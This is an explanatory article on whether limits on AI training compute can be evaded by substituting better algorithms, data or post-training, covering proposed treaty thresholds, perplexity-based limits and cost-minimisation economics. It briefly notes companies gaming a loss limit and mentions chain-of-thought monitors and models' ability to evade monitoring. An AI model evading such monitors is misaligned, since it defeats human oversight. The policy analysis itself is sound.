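# Whether limits on AI training compute are undone by substitution

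## What a compute cap limits, and what else goes into a capable model

A compute cap limits how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Grok 4, the largest training run at the time, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Policymakers who want to slow or supervise the most capable models often start with computation because it is the easiest ingredient to control. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the reasons: big training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and operations are easy to count.

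Suppose a developer wants a model that reaches a fixed level of performance. With today's methods, training it would take 10²⁶ FLOP, but the law allows only 10²⁵. The developer could give up, or it could pay researchers to find a method that needs a tenth of the computation, buy better training data, or shift its effort to kinds of training that the law does not count. Economists call these alternatives substitution. If some mix of them works, the developer still gets its model, but makes it differently and at a different cost. Whether substitution undoes the cap depends on whether the developer can still reach the target, how much that costs, and how long it takes. A cap that makes a model five times more expensive or delays it by three years has had an effect, even if the developer eventually builds the model.

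### The inputs

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn text into predictions. Training adjusts the parameters, and training compute is the total number of operations (FLOP) this takes. Hardware speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, 5,000 such chips running without pause would take a little over ten weeks to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

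Data is the material the model learns from. It may be web pages and books, examples that people write to order, or problems with answers that a computer can check. It may also be the output of a stronger model, in which case the practice is called distillation. Data and compute are not independent, because every piece of text costs operations to process. For the transformer, the design behind today's language models, a common approximation is

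compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. Hoffmann and colleagues' "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that the best use of a fixed budget was roughly 20 tokens for each parameter. On that rule 10²⁶ FLOP pays for a model of about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens of text, and 10²⁵ FLOP pays for about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. The cap shrinks the model and its reading list together, each by a factor of about three. The developer cannot make up for this by adding text, since more text uses up the same budget. It can try to choose better text.

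Algorithmic efficiency covers what the developer knows about how to train. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Multiplying training compute by efficiency gives effective compute, which is the quantity that matters to a developer with a fixed target. In the example:

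- Today's methods, no cap: 10²⁶ FLOP × efficiency of 1 = 10²⁶ effective.
- Better methods, under the cap: 10²⁵ FLOP × efficiency of 10 = 10²⁶ effective.

Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency assumes that a tenfold gain from better algorithms is worth as much as a tenfold gain from hardware, whatever the size of the run. But some algorithmic improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they save proportionally more compute in larger runs, so they help a developer limited to 10²⁵ FLOP less than their reputation suggests.

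Cunningham and colleagues model efficiency as the product of research labour, experimental compute (the computation that goes into finding and testing improvements), and increasingly AI systems that do part of the research. These systems also use compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

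Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that never reached a public product. They report similar ratios for Chinese companies and for an open research model, OLMo 3. So a rule that covers only the final training run applies to a small part of what a laboratory does with its chips. The figures come from outside estimates and a few disclosures, and nobody outside the companies knows what the experiments consist of. Some may be large enough to reach a compute cap.

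### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the measurement of capability

Developers train a model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from a large body of text to predict each token from the ones before it. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it one half would have a loss of 0.69.

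Loss is useful because it falls in a regular way as compute rises. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws, and Heim and Koessler base much of their case for regulating by compute on them. Loss also gives a clean way to measure efficiency, by checking how much less compute it now takes to match an old model's loss. Cunningham and colleagues say that, measured this way against GPT-2, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

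In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind of answer more likely. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, which covers all changes to the parameters after pretraining. Post-training also includes fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pretraining compute in most cases and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They also cited estimates that post-training enhancements could improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5- to 20-fold would.

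A gain of that size would cover the factor of ten in the example, but only if it came from new post-training methods. The 10²⁶ FLOP that the developer needs with "today's methods" already reflects the post-training that developers now do. The cost figure is also dated, because it predates the reasoning models that made reinforcement learning a large item in training budgets.

Pretraining loss is a poor measure of skills that a model picks up in reinforcement learning, so researchers also measure capability with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Any one benchmark is narrow, and models soon reach its maximum score. Indices are meant to address this by putting results from many benchmarks on one scale. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index and report that it rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Their estimated slope works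 out at about 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute, so the developer in the example must gain 15 points from other sources. They warn that the index has flaws, as does its main rival, the time horizon from the evaluation organisation METR, which measures how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete.

### Four kinds of cap

People use the word "cap", or "threshold", for rules that do quite different things, and each leaves the developer different ways to substitute.

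Reporting thresholds don't limit how much compute a developer may use. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents for models above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to notify the government at 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds should be used this way, to pick out models for closer inspection. Because these laws don't restrict compute or any other input, they give developers hardly any reason to substitute other inputs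 for compute, beyond avoiding paperwork. They also rely on companies' own reports, and Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical means of checking the reported figures.

A cap on a single training run does limit developers, but how much depends almost entirely on which computation counts. If the cap covers only pretraining, a developer can still run unlimited smaller experiments, hire more researchers, buy better data and add any amount of reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, partly because developers and their customers repeatedly fine-tune the same model and nobody could keep re-measuring it. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who proposes a hard limit in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, would count even more. The accounting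 rule in Keep the Future Human includes data preparation and, if another model produced the data, that model's computation, back to the point where a person made a significant change. Under this rule, a developer could not escape the cap by distilling a bigger model.

Even a count that broad does not limit algorithmic efficiency. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a global halt, see this as the main gap in a limit on compute alone. Their draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would read the training code to check.

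A limit on how many chips a developer may hold slows all of its computation, because experiments, reinforcement learning and the final training run share the same machines. If a company divided its compute as OpenAI did in 2024, a cap on final runs would affect about a tenth of its research compute, while a chip limit would affect all of it. Chip export controls are an existing example. Such a limit doesn't restrict data, research labour, how the developer divides its chips or how long it runs them. Scher and colleagues would ban clusters of more than 16 H100s (a data-centre chip from NVIDIA; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. They calculate that a cluster of 16 would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A developer can therefore reach a large total with few chips by running them for longer, but it will have little compute left for experiments during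 that time.

Finally, there are voluntary limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These policies mostly use capability thresholds rather than a number of operations: the company says in advance what a model would have to be able to do before development or release must wait for stronger safeguards. Because the threshold applies to capability itself, a company cannot get around it by substituting ingenuity for chips. But the company sets and judges its own tests, it has to train the model to some extent before testing it, and competitors that promised nothing can carry on. A company that instead pledged to stay below some number of FLOP could get around its pledge in the same ways as a legal ceiling.

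### The proposed thresholds

No treaty yet limits training compute, but several groups have drafted one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026), a survey of ways to enforce such a treaty, compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. The four are Aguirre's essay, the draft by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025), and the plan for a global "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025). In the table, a strict limit is a prohibition, and the last column gives the level at which a developer would need a licence or come under monitoring.

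| Proposal | Strict limit on total training (FLOP) | Strict limit on post-training (FLOP) | Strict limit on speed (FLOP/s) | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | – | 10²² FLOP; 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | – (licence for changes that add capability) | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
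| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ | – | 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The strict limits differ by a factor of a thousand, so how much compute a developer would have to substitute for depends on which one applies. A developer who needs 10²⁶ FLOP would be within both of the 10²⁷ limits (though it would need a licence from Miotti and colleagues' regulator), but would need ten times what Al Ramiah and colleagues allow and a hundred times what Scher and colleagues allow. Many existing models already exceed the lowest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above their limit by mid-2025. They want a separate limit on post-training because many of those models are free to download and cannot be recalled, so a treaty that counted only new pretraining would let anyone keep improving them.

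Some entries are less firm than they look. The survey lists 10²⁵ as a prohibition for Al Ramiah and colleagues (Koopmanschap is an author of both papers), but their paper gives it as an example of an initial ceiling that would bring closer scrutiny. Aguirre's speed limit applies to the rate at which a model computes its outputs, so it restricts the use of a finished model more than the training of a new one. A speed limit on training can be more restrictive than a cap on total compute. A cluster running at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s, would need more than three years to perform 10²⁷ operations.

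As efficiency rises, a fixed number of FLOP produces more capability. The obvious remedy is to lower the limit, but Koopmanschap and Barten show that smaller clusters are harder to detect. Satellites can reliably identify a site of about 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, while a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance. The 2026 plan in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* avoids choosing a FLOP limit. The United States and China would pause research on AI capabilities, each country would declare its computing infrastructure, and the whole world would temporarily stop all new training runs.

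## Three answers to whether substitution undoes a cap

Some people who write about compute policy expect substitution to undo a cap, some expect the cap to hold, and some think it will hold only if governments or companies limit more than compute. None of them denies that algorithmic efficiency rises or that compute matters. They disagree mostly about how much substitution can do and how quickly, partly because some are asking whether a developer can reach a fixed target and others whether it can keep up with a rival that owns more chips.

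### Substitution undoes the cap

People who hold this view reason in four steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency grows quickly.
2. Ideas travel. One laboratory's new method soon reaches the others through papers, job changes and imitation, and a limit on operations does nothing to stop it.
3. Finding new methods takes far less compute than training a leading model, so research continues under the cap.
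4. Developers who are short of compute put more effort into saving it.

If all this is true, a developer who needs 10²⁶ FLOP but may use only 10²⁵ can mostly just wait for training to become more efficient. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, efficiency gains would make up for the tenfold shortfall in a little over two years.

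Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) questions whether copying is enough, but it gives some good examples of ideas spreading between developers. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several laboratories released their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

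Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), provides the evidence that research takes little compute. Barnett analyzes caps that are stricter than a limit on one training run, because they limit an actor's total compute over a period (10²¹ FLOP a month, for instance) or the total AI hardware it may own. Even so, about half of the 36 improvements Barnett catalogued would have fitted under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2.

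The point about scarcity is more speculative. Barnett thinks researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit smaller models. But the catalogue covers years when the leading laboratories had plenty of compute, so it can't show what scarcity does. Critics of American chip export controls think scarcity has already had this effect. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model despite the controls, a January 2025 Brookings Institution commentary argued that the episode showed the limits of the controls.

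A disclosure from Anthropic in December 2026 supports this side. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that people overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, McCandlish put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many of them far below. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP on each run would have stopped it and left most of those Claude models alone. But McCandlish's figure is for single runs. Anthropic could also pay for many experiments, having spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as its Chinese competitors MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company with that much compute for everything else can do well under a ceiling on each run, but it might not under a limit on all its chips.

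Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. By the same reasoning, export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably already own enough hardware for the research. Critics of export controls use similar premises to argue against them. Barnett instead argues that governments should combine caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions, and co-authored the MIRI draft treaty that does so.

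Efficiency rose at the threefold rate while laboratories were adding experimental compute every year, so the rate is in some tension with the claim that research needs little compute. A cap on the final training run alone would let those experiments continue, but a tight limit on all computation might lower the rate, and Barnett accepts that very tight limits would slow progress. If the rate fell, the two-year estimate would be too short.

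### The cap holds

If a developer cuts training compute to get under a legal limit but keeps the same model design and training method, it gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler therefore describe training compute as hard to circumvent, since cutting it to escape a rule also cuts the capability that worried the regulator. They agree that efficiency improves, but they regard this as gradual progress across the field rather than one company evading a rule. The price of compute supports their view, since a developer that already knew how to make its model with a tenth of the compute would do so even without a cap. However, a cap can change how much the developer spends on finding such a method.

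When efficiency does improve, it improves for developers with a lot of compute too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set this out with a simple model. Let b be the number of operations a developer spends on training, p the performance of the resulting model, and f the state of algorithms, which turns one into the other:

p = f(b)

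Better algorithms raise the whole curve f, which has two effects. Reaching a given performance p takes fewer operations b, so more developers can afford it. A given b also yields higher performance, so every developer gets a better model from the same budget. Pilz and colleagues call the first the access effect and the second the performance effect.

The slope that Cunningham and colleagues estimated, about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for every tenfold increase in compute, puts numbers on this. Take as the target whatever 10²⁶ FLOP buys today, and let efficiency rise tenfold for everybody:

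| | Today | After a tenfold rise in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach the target | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Model made with 10²⁵ FLOP | 15 points below the target | at the target |
| Model made with 10²⁶ FLOP | at the target | 15 points above the target |

The falling requirement in the top row is the access effect, and the rising scores below it are the performance effect. The smaller developer has reached the old target but is still 15 points behind. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the companies that invest most in compute will usually find new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that others will reach the same capabilities later.

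Pilz and colleagues start with a developer's budget, so their full model has another step, in which hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys. Training a program to label pictures from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, about 200 times less. Pilz and colleagues report that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years and that the compute needed for this task halved every nine months. Over four years, those rates would cut the cost roughly 4-fold through hardware and 40-fold through algorithms, which together account for most of the fall. Under a cap on operations, cheaper hardware lets a developer reach the cap for less money, but only better algorithms or data let it train a stronger model at the cap.

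Finding better algorithms itself takes compute. Epoch AI points out that researchers often need big runs to check whether a method still works at scale. It considers a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute and asks whether any route to efficiency helps that company more than it helps the leaders. If a method helps both equally, the tenfold gap remains.

Inventing better methods probably doesn't favour the company with less compute. It can take risks on unusual designs that save compute, since it loses less than a leader does when a run fails. But the leaders can test more ideas and pay researchers more, and some inventions, including the transformer, depend on scale. The leaders can also copy others, because they read the same papers and hire from the same laboratories. Copying takes time, too. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps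 three months to train a model with it, and the rival would move on in the meantime. Training on a stronger model's outputs is the most promising route, and Epoch AI guesses that it makes the gap several times smaller without closing it. The leaders could also keep their best models for their own use or for chosen customers.

Epoch AI thinks companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the whole difference, though it admits that its evidence is limited and that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change this conclusion. It also says the gap could widen, because companies with more compute can run more copies of the best AI models as researchers, which may increasingly turn compute directly into algorithmic progress.

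Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute thresholds as a first filter for oversight and to revise them. Rising efficiency is a reason to lower a threshold, but regulators may also have reason to raise it, because models above it may turn out to be harmless and more small developers will cross it as training gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues would concentrate oversight on the companies that spend most on compute, which they think would deal with the most severe risks for a while. They also want governments and leading companies to use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare defences, for example by using the strongest models to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

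This is a good argument that a developer with fewer chips stays behind one with more, so an export control that keeps a rival country short of chips may be enough on its own. But a treaty that limits everyone to 10²⁵ FLOP leaves no developer with more compute to stay ahead, and the access effect steadily weakens it. In the table, the developer with 10²⁵ FLOP reaches the target. If the target is a model that can help someone design a biological weapon, the existence of a better model elsewhere does little to reduce the danger. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous capabilities proliferate over time and that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attack may be much easier than defence.

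### The cap holds only with other limits

Scher and colleagues, the MIRI researchers who drafted the treaty with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, start from the access effect and try to stop it by restricting research as well as compute. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than people at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think that may take decades, so a cap that lasts a few years would not be enough.

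Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research. The most predictable is the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. Inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third of the size each year to keep the same assurance about what people can build. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. At that rate, the allowance would have to shrink to about five chips after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. After that, inspectors would have to start monitoring consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and say that nobody should want to.

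Progress also comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Governments have time to adjust a threshold when the compute needed falls steadily, but they may get no warning of a jump. They also worry that someone will find a way of building AI outside deep learning, the family of methods behind today's models, that needs so much less compute that no plausible FLOP limit would cover it.

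The thresholds in the draft can change, either in negotiation or after the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues set them low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Their ceiling is only a little below the compute used to train strong recent models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). They expect models trained at the ceiling to be more capable, possibly much more, by the time any treaty begins. Lowering the ceiling repeatedly would make violations harder to detect, so the research restrictions matter partly because they reduce how often it has to be lowered.

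Scher and colleagues argue that restricting research is feasible, although it sounds even harder to enforce than counting chips. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, they argue, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and inspect permitted training runs. They compare this with existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research, but concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that there is no political will for the treaty.

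Their plan also depends on timing. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, just running it might produce algorithms that make up for the missing hardware, and a limit on training would no longer be enough. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would probably work if governments adopted it soon, but warned that delay could change this. Laboratories have since handed a growing part of their research to AI models, so it is now harder to adopt the treaty in time.

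#### Limiting the result instead of the inputs

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another way to close the gap in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor and argues that most of a model's abilities come from it. If so, the quality of that compression is a good common yardstick for AI companies. The measure is perplexity, whose logarithm is the pretraining loss. Pachocki expects unfamiliar and important capabilities to appear when OpenAI's log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, that is roughly the loss of a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half.

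Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki's example of a sufficient advance is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

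A limit on loss applies to what the pretraining inputs produce together, so a developer can't get around it by substituting one input for another within pretraining. If a developer finds a method that needs half the compute, it saves money but still has to stop when it reaches the limit. Better pretraining data doesn't get it past the limit either.

OpenAI's data suggest why this might matter soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures OpenAI published for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In one of the reactions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), a METR employee, speaking personally, preferred perplexity to compute as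 a basis for limits because gains in compute efficiency seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration. A cap on FLOP would not account for those gains.

Perplexity is awkward to compare between companies, however. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,450, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.69. Under a limit of 0.70 that ignored this difference, only the second company would have to stop. OpenAI employees replied that the correction is easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal.

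The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a fuller assessment, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Larsen, Lifland and Westover consider a simple version in which companies train no model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think this would be good, but worse than other ways of slowing AI development. They add to four difficulties that Pachocki named: comparing laboratories, connecting perplexity to practical tests, missing progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low loss can go. They aren't very worried about comparing laboratories, because a competent third party could build a shared test set.

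They worry more that companies could game the measure. The loss becomes infinite if a model ever gives the correct token a probability of zero, so a company could build a model that never produces the letter Z and get the worst possible score while keeping nearly all the model's abilities. Auditors would catch that, but a company could also change how it splits text into tokens, train on something other than next-token prediction, or include data that spoils the score. It might be unclear whether any of these counted as cheating. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data and, if necessary, train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

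Their next objection is what they call overhang. Companies would keep inventing better methods that they could not fully use, and these unused methods would accumulate. Someone could steal them, or a company could use them all at once when the limit ended, and progress would jump back towards its old path. Larsen and colleagues note that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and they still think the delay is worth having unless the later burst does more harm than the delay did good. But they would like the proposal much better if it also restricted algorithmic research on pretraining. That brings them close to the MIRI draft, although they started from a limit on results and Scher and colleagues started from a limit on compute.

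A loss limit doesn't cover reinforcement learning or other post-training. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress such a limit would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the capability of the best models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On that estimate, a loss limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies, which would have a strong reason to put more into post-training under such a limit.

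Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects on similar grounds. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes OpenAI's disclosure and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but argues that a limit should not rest on loss alone. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, and Kaplan notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its much more capable o1 had almost the same loss. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan also fears that the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach models unintended behaviour. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

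If Kaplan is right, a limit on loss would cause substitution of its own and make the resulting models less safe. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers to return to compute caps, provided they cover AI research as well as training runs.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement would shrink if people knew the answers to a few factual questions:

- How well do research, data and reinforcement learning replace compute when a developer must reach a fixed target? If they replace it easily, a cap adds little to the bill, and if they replace it badly, the cost climbs steeply as the cap tightens.
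- What did producers in other industries do when an input ran short or a government capped it? Barnett and the critics of export controls expect scarcity to produce methods that save the scarce input, and farming, fishing and manufacturing have much longer records than AI.
- Can efficiency research go on without much compute? Barnett's catalogue points to yes for about half of past improvements, while Epoch AI stresses how much laboratories spend on experiments.
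- Do efficiency gains work at the scale a cap allows? If the best ones are scale-dependent, an average of threefold a year overstates what a capped developer gets.
- Can better data, copied outputs and reinforcement learning take the place of pretraining compute? Epoch AI expects a saving of several times from copied outputs, and Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone might be enough to reach a very dangerous target.
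- How far have developers short of chips actually got? People cite DeepSeek for its efficiency and also for the compute it still lacked.
- How long does a cap delay a fixed target? The answer depends on the rate of efficiency growth under the cap, which may be well below the rate that laboratories achieved without one.

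## How the cheapest input mix changes when one input is capped

Economists have a standard way to work out how well research, data and reinforcement learning can replace compute. They fix a target, find the cheapest mix of inputs that reaches it, and calculate how the mix and its cost change when one input becomes more expensive or scarcer.

### Reaching a fixed target at the lowest cost

The theory started with households. Suppose a household wants to reach a certain level of satisfaction, which economists call utility, and many different bundles of goods would get it there. Its Hicksian demand, named after the British economist John Hicks, is the cheapest of those bundles at current prices. The expenditure function gives the cost of that bundle. With prices p, quantities x and a utility target u, it is

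e(p, u) = the lowest value of p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ for which U(x) ≥ u

and the Hicksian demand h(p, u) is the set of quantities that achieves this lowest value.

Ordinary (Marshallian) demand instead assumes a fixed budget. Marshallian and Hicksian demand can move in opposite directions when a price rises. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) recalls the story of Irish peasants who lived mostly on potatoes. A higher potato price could make them so poor that they gave up other food and bought more potatoes. Hicksian demand rules this out because it assumes that the household gets whatever extra money it needs to stay equally satisfied. The change in relative prices alone never leads the household to buy more of the good whose price rose.

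The producer's problem has the same mathematics as the household's, with an AI developer in place of the household and a capability target in place of the utility target. In Saporiti's lecture notes, *Producer Theory*, a firm minimises p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ subject to f(x₁, …, xₙ) ≥ q, where f turns inputs into output and q is the output the firm wants. The solution is the firm's conditional factor demand ("conditional" because it depends on q), and the lowest cost is its cost function.

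A small example makes this concrete. Let a developer use two inputs, compute (T) and everything else (Z), and let

capability = √(T × Z)

Each input costs 1 per unit, and the target is 100, so T × Z must equal 10,000. The developer could use 50 units of compute and 200 of the other input for 250, or 80 and 125 for 205. The cheapest choice is 100 of each, for 200.

The economist Ronald Shephard proved in 1953 that when the price of an input rises slightly, the lowest cost rises at a rate equal to the quantity of that input the buyer uses. This result is called Shephard's lemma. A developer that uses 100 units of compute pays about 1 more if the price goes up by 0.01. Adjusting its input mix slightly saves almost nothing, because the mix was already the cheapest. In the example, the lowest cost at a compute price of p is 200√p, and its derivative, 100/√p, is the developer's demand for compute.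 If the price rises by 10%, the developer cuts compute to about 95 units and pays 209.8 in total, compared with 210 if it had not adjusted.

### A price rise and a quantity cap

A cap on compute limits how much a developer can use without changing the price, whereas a tax on chips raises the price and leaves the quantity up to the developer.

Suppose the law allows 60 units of compute. To reach 100, the developer needs 10,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 167 units of the other input, so a 40% cut in compute raises its bill by 13%, from 200 to 227. A tax could produce the same choice of inputs by raising the price of compute to about 2.78, but the developer's bill would then be 60 × 2.78 + 167 ≈ 333. The extra 107, compared with the cap, would go to the government.

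The price of 2.78 is the shadow price of the cap, meaning the price at which the developer would freely choose 60 units. Deaton and Muellbauer (1981), in *Functional Forms for Labor Supply and Commodity Demands*, give the general relation. If p is the market price, p* the shadow price and C the ordinary cost function, then

capped cost = C at the price p* − (p* − p) × cap

In the example, 227 = 333 − 1.78 × 60. The 1.78 is also what the developer would pay, on top of the market price, for permission to use one more unit of compute, because that unit would save it 2.78 units of the other input. If developers could trade such permissions, or buy chips on a black market, the amount they paid above the market price would tend towards 1.78.

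Economists first worked out the theory for households under rationing. Tobin and Houthakker studied how a ration on one good changes demand for others in *The Effects of Rationing on Demand Elasticities* (1950). Deaton and Muellbauer point out that this approach describes behaviour only near the point where the ration begins to bind. Neary and Roberts extended the theory to rations of any size using shadow prices, which they call virtual prices, in *The Theory of Household Behaviour under Rationing*, a 1978 working paper published in 1980. Deaton and Muellbauer apply the idea to unemployment, which forces people to take more free time than they want. The virtual wage is the wage at which people would have chosen that much free time.

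The distinction matters for compute because the proposed caps are often far below what developers want to use. For small cuts, the extra cost in the example is approximately one hundredth of the square of the cut. This approximation gives 216 at a cap of 60, close to the true figure of 227, but at a cap of 10 it gives 281 when the true figure is 1,010. Evidence from mild restrictions can therefore be a poor guide to the effects of severe ones.

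Podkaminer (1984), in *A Generalized Theory of Household Behavior under Rationing*, objects that Neary and Roberts treat a ration as an amount the household must consume, when it is usually only a maximum. A compute cap is also a maximum, so a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP does not constrain a developer who wants to use 10²⁶. Podkaminer also gives a case with two rationed goods in which the virtual prices have no unique solution. That problem does not arise in the example here, which caps only one input.

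Podkaminer adds that governments often prefer softer limits, such as an electricity tariff that steps up above a certain level of use. Licences and reporting thresholds for AI training resemble these tariffs. If the 60-unit cap were instead a licensing threshold with a fixed compliance cost, the developer would keep using 100 units of compute as long as that cost was less than the 27 it saved by crossing the threshold.

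The Hicksian calculation fits a developer that wants a particular capability. A company with a fixed budget of 200 would instead spend 60 on compute under the same cap and 140 on the other input. Its model would reach a capability of √(60 × 140) ≈ 92, about 8% lower in the example's units than without the cap.

### How much depends on the elasticity of substitution

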